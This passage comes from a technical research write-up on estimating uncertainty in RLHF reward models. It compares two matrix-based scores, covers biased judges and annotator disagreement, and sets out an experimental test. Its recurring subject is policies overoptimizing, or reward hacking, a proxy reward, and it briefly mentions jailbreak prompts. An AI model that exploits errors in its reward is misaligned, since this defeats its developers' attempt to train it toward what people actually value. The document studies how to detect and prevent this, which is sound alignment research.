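where A is the information about w alone, D is the information about a alone, and C measures their overlap. With one reward feature and one bias feature that have a correlation of 0.9 across the comparisons, only 19 percent of the judge's information remains. An adjusted score would then be 2.3 times as high. If the bias could lie along any reward feature, judge labels would add no information about w, and only trusted human labels would reduce the uncertainty.

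They tested this idea with 17 judges on an archive from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). Selecting comparisons by adjusted rather than unadjusted information reduced the policy's average regret by 29 percent. However, regret was measured against a model of human preferences, and accuracy in predicting held-out human choices rose only from 58.21 to 58.27 percent. The adjustment also needs earlier human and judge labels to learn the bias features. In a simulation with few such labels, adjusted selection did worse than unadjusted selection.

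Judge labels can still be useful when they are biased. In the same tests, using only the 32 to 512 current human labels gave a regret of 0.018, and adding randomly selected judge labels reduced it to 0.005.

A developer can look for this failure by asking trusted annotators to relabel a random sample of pairs, coding a win for the first response as 1 and a loss as 0, and averaging (judge label − trusted label)·d. A clearly nonzero average shows which directions the bias affects. M can't reveal the bias, because it doesn't depend on the choices either. Disagreement within an ensemble is also unlikely to reveal it, because members trained on the same labels tend to learn the same bias. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a model that predicts a variance for each reward and reports that its uncertainty responds to corrupted labels as well as to unfamiliar domains. But a learned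 variance probably wouldn't reflect a consistent bias, which doesn't make labels contradict each other the way random corruption does.

### Annotators who want different things

Pooling annotators' choices can produce a reward that differs from a response's average value to the people concerned, even if every annotator answers honestly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Its example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users come from high-income families and prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students.

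Suppose including this information raises an answer's value by 10 points for the 20 percent of users with low incomes and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. Including it then adds 1.2 points on average. But if all users pick the answer they prefer, the answer without it wins 80 percent of the time, and the Bradley-Terry model scores that answer 1.39 higher. After 10,000 comparisons, a unit difference along this feature has an S score of 0.01. If the information were worth only 2 points to low-income users, the answer without it would be better on average, but users would make the same choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, even with unlimited data.

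They also prove that the Bradley-Terry model instead ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of uniformly chosen pairs and no restriction on the reward function. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that the winner by Borda count may lose to another option in a direct vote. For instance, if 60 percent of annotators rank A above B above C, and 40 percent rank B above C above A, a majority prefers A to each alternative. But A wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average and B wins 70 percent, so B gets the highest reward.

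Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured such a distortion in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*. They trained a language model to predict what happens when a simulated robot pushes a cube. A truthful judge then picked whichever of two candidate outcomes was closer to what actually happened. Further training with the Bradley-Terry loss moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that occurred in none of the enumerated cases. More comparisons didn't help, because even the optimum of the loss has this error. When they instead trained on the same comparisons with a likelihood that included the judge's rule, the model put at most 1.4 percentage points on such outcomes.

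This model predicts outcomes rather than rewards, so the numbers don't apply to reward models. Another finding is more relevant to preference data. When they drew most candidates from the model's own predictions, the optimum ranked outcomes differently from the Borda count in 107 of 153 conditions. Developers often sample responses from a policy too, so their choice of pairs can change the reward that the fit approaches, even with unlimited labels. At best, S measures the distance to that reward, not to the average value.

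Even with hidden context, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average value under mild conditions if the individual deviations from the average are independent and have the same distribution for every response. The Pell Grant example violates this condition because the benefit is large for a few people and the cost is small for many.

Siththaranjan and colleagues train models that predict a distribution of values for each response, in order to detect hidden context. They compute r², the variance of the predicted means divided by the sum of that variance and the average predicted variance. On HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. Computing r² across prompts mixes in the arbitrary prompt offsets, so it is safer to compute it within each prompt and then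 average.

The predicted distributions can also make the reward more cautious. The standard reward model for the combined data scored the harmful response higher for 25 percent of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. Ranking by the lowest 1 percent of a predicted distribution reduced this to 13 percent, but accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2 percent, compared with 68.2 percent for the standard model. Like the low quantile that Fang and colleagues used for best-of-n selection, this ranking addresses disagreement among annotators rather than a lack of data.

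A separate test can show that no single reward fits the choices. If many annotators compare A with B, B with C, and C with A, the three log-odds of choosing the first answer over the second should sum to zero under any single reward and the Bradley-Terry model. In Dong and colleagues' cycle the sum is 2.08, and with 100 labels per pair its standard error is about 0.37. A sum near zero doesn't rule out hidden context, since the choice about the Pell Grant involves only two answers and can't form a cycle.

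When the source of disagreement is known, the developer can make it an input or train separate heads, for example for helpfulness and harmlessness, each with its own S. Otherwise, the developer can avoid the failure by collecting numerical ratings of single responses, for which M is the right matrix. Computing M from comparisons does not help, because it has the same failure. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that least-squares regression on people's utilities converges to the average utility even with hidden context. This requires ratings on a common scale. Thumbs-up labels would not be enough, because they record how many people approve of a response but not how much it matters to them.

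## Testing a score before relying on it

In theory, S is the right matrix for comparisons, but M could predict errors just as well in practice. That would happen if the differences within pairs were spread over the embedding space in the same way as the embeddings themselves, or if most errors occurred on responses unlike anything in the data. No published experiment appears to compare M and S directly on a language model's rewards. The nearest evidence comes from tests of AdvPO, which uses M, and from a benchmark of rules for choosing which pairs to label, which uses differences.

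### Predicting the gap between learned and gold rewards

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested the M score on Anthropic HH (the HH-RLHF data) and TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit post summaries. For each dataset, they trained a gold reward model with 13 billion parameters and used it to relabel half of the preference data, sampling each label from the Bradley-Terry probability. They then flipped 30 percent of the labels at random and trained a proxy reward model with 7 billion parameters on the resulting data. The proxy's accuracy on validation pairs was 69 percent for Anthropic HH and 76 percent for TL;DR.

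Next, they trained a policy against the proxy with PPO for 1,500 steps, setting the KL coefficient to 0 to maximize overoptimization. Every 10 steps they logged the policy's responses with their gold reward, proxy reward and uncertainty. For comparison, they measured the disagreement within two ensembles, one of three 7B models and one of three 3B models. The 3B ensemble has about as many parameters in total as the single 7B model used for the M score. The table shows the correlation of each uncertainty estimate with the gap between proxy and gold rewards.

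| Uncertainty estimate | Anthropic HH | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| M score from one 7B model | 0.984 | 0.994 |
| Ensemble of three 7B models | 0.980 | 0.909 |
| Ensemble of three 3B models | 0.787 | −0.594 |

Adding two more 3B models to the small ensemble didn't fix its failure on TL;DR. The M score still rose with the gap in a repeat of the experiment with a 3B policy and a 3B reward model.

Correlations this high are plausible only for averages over many responses, and both averages rise during training. If the gap grew in proportion to the number of steps and the score grew with the square root of that number, their correlation would be 0.98, whatever caused either to grow. The step number would correlate with the gap about as well as the score does.

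A score can rank responses in the wrong order at every step and still correlate strongly with their errors overall. For example, two responses at step 100 might have scores of 0.10 and 0.12 and errors of 0.5 and 0.3, while two at step 1,000 have scores of 0.30 and 0.32 and errors of 2.1 and 1.9. The correlation across all four is 0.98, but at each step the response with the higher score has the smaller error, so a penalty based on the score would favor the response with the larger error.

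A score can fail this test, as the 3B ensemble's did on TL;DR. Comparing M with a Gaussian process, which estimates uncertainty from a response's similarity to 2,000 training examples, provides somewhat better evidence for M. On TL;DR, the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimate rose sharply between steps 100 and 500, while the proxy and gold rewards still agreed, but the M score did not rise. On Anthropic HH, the two methods performed similarly.

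None of this helps in choosing between M and S, because the S score would probably rise during training too, and all the methods in the comparison measure uncertainty about single responses. Part of the gap also comes from the flipped labels, which change the scale of the proxy's rewards regardless of coverage. They lower a win probability of 0.88 to 0.65, so a proxy that fitted the labels perfectly would shrink a gold reward difference of 2 to about 0.6.

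In the same setup, PPO's gold reward rose and then fell while its proxy reward kept rising. AdvPO kept the gold reward high and stayed closer to the starting policy. Its uncertainty also remained stable, but this is weak evidence because stable uncertainty was one of the criteria for choosing its radius b.

### Policies trained on human preferences

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on the original human labels and used a KL coefficient of 0.05. They compared the resulting policies on 200 prompts from Anthropic HH and 100 from TL;DR. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. If its two verdicts disagreed or it declared a tie, three people voted.

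The table gives win, tie and loss rates in percent for the first method named in each row. The margin is the win rate minus the loss rate, and its standard error is calculated from the published rates and the number of prompts. LWUN-s, the per-response penalty, uses the M score without a baseline. The 3B and 7B ensembles each contain three models. The LoRA ensemble has five sets of small trainable add-on weights. "PPO with references" subtracts the reward of a reference response but applies no uncertainty penalty.

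| Comparison | Anthropic HH | Margin | TL;DR | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LWUN-s against PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 6.5 ± 5.5 | 50 / 20 / 30 | 20 ± 9 |
| LWUN-s against 3B ensemble | 39.5 / 29.5 / 31.0 | 8.5 ± 5.9 | 64 / 8 / 26 | 38 ± 9 |
| AdvPO against PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 11.0 ± 5.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 | 57 ± 8 |
| AdvPO against PPO with references | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25.0 | 10.0 ± 5.5 | 55 / 6 / 39 | 16 ± 10 |
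| AdvPO against LWUN-s | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 11.5 ± 5.4 | 67 / 3 / 30 | 37 ± 9 |
| AdvPO against LoRA ensemble | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19.0 | 46.5 ± 5.6 | 84 / 0 / 16 | 68 ± 7 |
| AdvPO against 3B ensemble | 43.0 / 26.5 / 30.5 | 12.5 ± 6.0 | 77 / 3 / 20 | 57 ± 8 |
| AdvPO against 3B ensemble with references | 38.0 / 40.5 / 21.5 | 16.5 ± 5.3 | 76 / 5 / 19 | 57 ± 8 |
| AdvPO against 7B ensemble | 29.3 / 48.8 / 21.9 | 7.4 | 60 / 7 / 33 | 27 ± 9 |
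| AdvPO against AdvPO without references | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 6.0 ± 5.8 | 74 / 9 / 17 | 57 ± 8 |

(The Anthropic HH rates against the 7B ensemble aren't multiples of 0.5, so they can't come from exactly 200 prompts, and the table gives no standard error for them.)

A penalty based on M probably helps. LWUN-s beat PPO by a little over two standard errors on TL;DR and by about one on Anthropic HH. AdvPO beat PPO by more than two standard errors on both. But there was only one round of judgments, and checkpoints were chosen differently for PPO and AdvPO. The PPO checkpoint was the one with the highest validation reward, which can favor an overoptimized policy. For AdvPO, the rule also required that uncertainty not keep rising. Some of AdvPO's advantage may therefore come from stopping earlier, and running PPO with the same stopping rule would have helped test this.

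The last row comes closest to testing the subtraction of a baseline, since both versions use M and only one subtracts reference responses. The margin is large on TL;DR but only about one standard error on Anthropic HH. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of subtraction on uncertainty. On TL;DR, AdvPO beats PPO by 57 points but PPO with references by only 16, which suggests that references help even without a penalty, perhaps by removing the noise from prompt offsets. However, references did not help the 3B ensemble on TL;DR, where AdvPO beat both versions by 57 points.

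No method in the table uses S, so two of the four combinations of matrix and query have no result here. Later work does not test them either. The distance penalty in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses neither matrix. *RewardUQ* (2026), a systematic comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, measures accuracy and calibration (how well the stated uncertainty matches the actual errors). It finds that the model's size and initialization matter most and that most earlier work could have benefited from different design choices. Switching between M and S could therefore matter less than changing the starting model, so a test needs several model sizes and initializations. RewardUQ's open-source package may be convenient for running such a test.

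### Choosing pairs by the information they add

Shen and colleagues tested difference scores for another purpose, choosing which pairs to send to annotators. They compared eight selection rules on three language models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B) and two datasets (the helpful and harmless parts of Anthropic's data), with five random seeds. Gold reward models supplied the labels. The learned reward model was a network with three hidden layers of 64 units. Its inputs were fixed embeddings from the language model.

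In each round, a rule selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs from 20,000 candidates, and the network trained again with the new labels. The evaluation used 2,000 test prompts with 500 responses each. It measured how well the network ranked the responses to each prompt and the gold reward of its top choice.

Two versions of D-optimal design, a method from the classical statistics of experiments, gave the best and most stable results. D-optimal design chooses the pairs that maximize the determinant of the Fisher information matrix I. In the Gaussian approximation, the volume of the region of plausible heads is proportional to 1/√det I, so a larger determinant means a smaller region. Adding one pair with difference vector d and win probability p multiplies the determinant by

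1 + p(1−p) dᵀI⁻¹d.

The last factor, dᵀI⁻¹d, is the squared uncertainty score of the difference, with the information matrix in place of S. For example, let I be diagonal with entries 100 and 4, and consider three candidate pairs whose difference vectors have length 1:

| Pair | p | p(1−p) | dᵀI⁻¹d | Increase in the determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-covered direction, even odds | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25% |
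| Poorly covered direction, obvious winner | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.25 | 0.25% |
| Poorly covered direction, even odds | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 6.25% |

A rule that ignores p(1−p) gives the same score to both pairs in the poorly covered direction, although one adds 25 times as much information as the other.

Searching every subset of 20,000 candidates is infeasible, so the method starts with all of them included and calculates how fast the determinant would fall as the weight of each pair decreased. This rate is proportional to p(1−p)dᵀI⁻¹d, where I now sums over the candidates. The method therefore picks pairs with a high squared difference score, weighted by p(1−p). Another rule in the benchmark, det(XtX), maximizes the determinant of Σ ddᵀ, so it differs from D-optimal design only in omitting the weight. The benchmark therefore compares a weighted difference score with an unweighted one, and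 the weighted score did better. The past-aware version of D-optimal design also adds the information from earlier labels to I.

Shen and colleagues attribute the success of D-optimal design to its p(1−p) weight, which balances the length of the difference vector against how close the pair is to even odds. The unweighted rule tends to pick pairs with long difference vectors, which often have an obvious winner. A rule that picks the largest predicted reward gaps has the same weakness. The entropy rule picks the pairs closest to even odds, but it doesn't use the difference vectors, so it may select two nearly identical responses.

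All the methods improved in most cases when they could also select pairs of responses to different prompts. The entropy rule gained the most, perhaps because evenly matched responses to different prompts still have long difference vectors. The evaluation tested rankings of responses to the same prompt, so cross-prompt labels helped with the choices that matter in policy training. The benefit of sharing a network across prompts evidently outweighed the indirectness of these labels. But the labels came from gold models, which put all responses on one scale, so the experiment provides no evidence that people can make such comparisons. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that the true reward may change too abruptly between prompts for labels on one to help with another.

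These results are only indirect evidence for a penalty based on S. Missing a useful pair during selection wastes a little effort, and the next round can correct the mistake, but a penalty that misses an unreliable reward fails because optimization pushes the policy toward such errors. The benchmark also selected the best of 500 responses by learned reward, without subtracting uncertainty. In addition, a better reward model may not produce a better policy. Du and colleagues' selection rule accounts for this by giving more weight to reward errors that change the policy's choices.

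The benchmark also includes no rule based on the sum of eeᵀ, and every candidate is a pair, so no baseline has to be chosen. The benchmark's difference vectors come from a 64-dimensional layer, which a thousand labels can cover far better than a 4,096-dimensional one.

### A direct test of M against S

A test of the two matrices has to compare responses to the same prompt at the same point in training. The procedure below needs a gold reward model, a set of preference pairs and one ordinary PPO run.

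1. Label the pairs by sampling from the gold model's Bradley-Terry probabilities, without extra flips, and train a reward model on them. Then train a policy against it with a small KL coefficient for 1,500 steps, and save a checkpoint every 300 steps. For each of 500 held-out prompts, sample 16 responses from the starting policy and from every checkpoint, 48,000 in all. Sample another eight per prompt from the starting policy and average their embeddings to form the baseline.

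2. Compute M and S from the same training pairs with the same ridge term. Using the same λ is a fair match because M and S have equal expected values when responses are independent draws and embeddings vary only within prompts, around a mean of zero. Repeat the calculation with λ 100 times smaller and 100 times larger. If the better matrix changes with λ, the test has not separated the two. Also try M after subtracting the overall mean embedding.

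3. Compare the spectra. Separate lists of eigenvalues aren't enough, because M and S may have similar eigenvalues along different directions. Instead, compute the generalized eigenvalues c of Σ ddᵀ relative to Σ eeᵀ, restricted to directions in which the policy's responses to a prompt vary. If every c is above 0.5, the ratio of the S score to the M score varies by at most a factor of two, so the choice of matrix makes little difference. If some are below 0.01, the S score is more than ten times the M score in those directions, and the remaining steps are worth the effort.

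4. Score all the sampled responses with each matrix, once with the response embedding as the query and once after subtracting the baseline. Add the plain length of the baseline-subtracted query as a control, since both matrices give longer queries higher scores. The response's length in tokens is another useful control.

5. Measure the error in each response's lead over the baseline, that is, its reward minus the average reward of the eight baseline responses. Compute this lead with the learned reward and with the gold reward, multiply all the learned leads by one constant that fits them best to the gold leads at the starting policy, and take the absolute difference. Prompt offsets cancel in both leads.

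6. For each prompt and checkpoint, compute the correlation between the scores and errors of the 16 responses, then average over prompts. Never pool checkpoints before computing the correlation.

The average error can hide the errors that a policy exploits. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) notes that comparing mean proxy and gold rewards misses disagreements among the highest rewards. It instead standardizes the rewards and compares their whole distributions on 2,000 unseen instructions every 300 steps. In the test above, a simple safeguard is to report results separately for the tenth of responses with the highest learned reward and check whether their errors are mostly overestimates.

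The leads can also show whether the uncertainty estimates are calibrated. The 2026 survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (not the textbook with the same main title cited earlier) describes how regression on feature differences can yield confidence intervals for reward contrasts, such as the lead over a baseline. Intervals extending two standard deviations on either side of the predicted leads should contain about 95 percent of the gold leads. The standard deviation should come from the Fisher information with its p(1−p) weights, because the plain S score is not in the right units.

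Even a perfect score would have a correlation far below 0.98 in step 6, because uncertainty determines only the typical size of an error, and the error on a particular response may be small by luck. If the errors were Gaussian with exactly the predicted standard deviations, and those standard deviations varied by half their mean, the correlation would be about 0.5.

A single reward model's errors all depend on the same error in its head, so thousands of responses do not provide thousands of independent tests. A tester can get more by sampling new labels from the gold model 20 times and refitting only the head on the stored embeddings, with a different random starting head each time. Each response's squared error, averaged over the 20 refits, can then be compared with its squared uncertainty score. If all 20 heads started from the same weights, they would not differ at all along directions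 the training data does not cover, so the spread among them alone would miss the error there. Training complete reward models from several pretrained starting points also captures uncertainty from the layers below the head.

### Planting a feature that no comparison tests

In the quality-and-formatting example, M gave a low score to a feature that never differed within a pair. To see whether this also happens in a real reward model, a developer can choose three markers, such as short closing sentences with different wording, and add two of them to the training responses. The first, the shared marker, goes into both responses in half of the pairs. The second, the compared marker, goes into one randomly chosen response in every pair. The third, the absent marker, does not appear in training.

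The gold model should judge the original texts without the markers. The developer then adds a chosen value for the compared marker to the gold rewards before sampling the labels. The shared marker's value doesn't affect the labels, so it can be anything, and a good score has to be high when two responses differ in that marker.

With 10,000 pairs, a ridge term of 1 and a separate coordinate of length 1 for each marker, the scores for adding a marker to an otherwise identical response would be about:

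| Marker | Training responses containing it | M score | S score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 10,000, always both in a pair | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Compared | 10,000, always one in a pair | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Absent | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The shared and compared markers are equally common, so M can't distinguish them. The absent marker confirms that M detects unfamiliar text.

In a real network, the markers won't have separate coordinates. After training, the developer should take new responses, add each marker in turn, and record the change in the embedding, the change in reward and the score of the embedding change. If the embedding barely changes when the shared marker is added, all the scores will be low, and the experiment needs a more noticeable marker. If the embedding moves along directions that other comparisons cover, S will be lower than 1. Similar sentences that annotators did compare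 may or may not justify this lower score. Comparing the reward change across several reward models can help the developer tell. If the models give the shared marker very different rewards while S is low, S understates the uncertainty.

### Interpreting the results

The table lists the main patterns that the test can produce.

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| S with a baseline predicts errors best and is high for the shared marker | Untested differences within prompts cause many of the errors, which favors S |
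| M with a baseline predicts errors equally well but is low for the shared marker | Most errors occur on text unlike the training data, but the policy could still exploit shared features |
| Subtracting the baseline helps more than changing the matrix | Features common to all answers to a prompt dominated the original scores |
| The length of the query predicts errors as well as either score | Distance from the starting policy is enough, and the comparisons in the matrix add nothing |
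| The scores follow the errors across checkpoints but not within prompts | The scores mainly track training progress, so early stopping may work as well as a penalty |
| S predicts the errors of refitted heads but not of fully retrained models | Much of the uncertainty lies below the head, where neither matrix can measure it |

A score should improve the choice of responses as well as predict errors. The check that needs the least compute is to select the best of the 16 stored responses to each prompt under each penalized reward, then compare the gold rewards of the selections. To match the penalties' strength, each score is multiplied by a constant that makes its average square equal the average squared error on held-out responses from the starting policy. Without this adjustment, one matrix may do better only because it produced a larger penalty.

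If the selections differ, the remaining step is to train a policy with each penalty. The variance penalty from Hahami and colleagues avoids tuning a separate weight for each score. With β = 0.05, it subtracts 0.9 points from a response whose rescaled standard deviation is 0.3. All the policies should use the same β and the same rule for choosing checkpoints, and each should be trained with several random seeds. The comparison should also include a policy with no penalty.

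With 200 test prompts, a win margin typically has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test could easily miss a true advantage of 5 points. About 1,000 prompts would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. If S predicts errors better but the policies reach the same gold reward, the policy may not have moved far in the directions where the matrices disagree. Longer training or a smaller β would show whether the advantage appears when the policy moves further.
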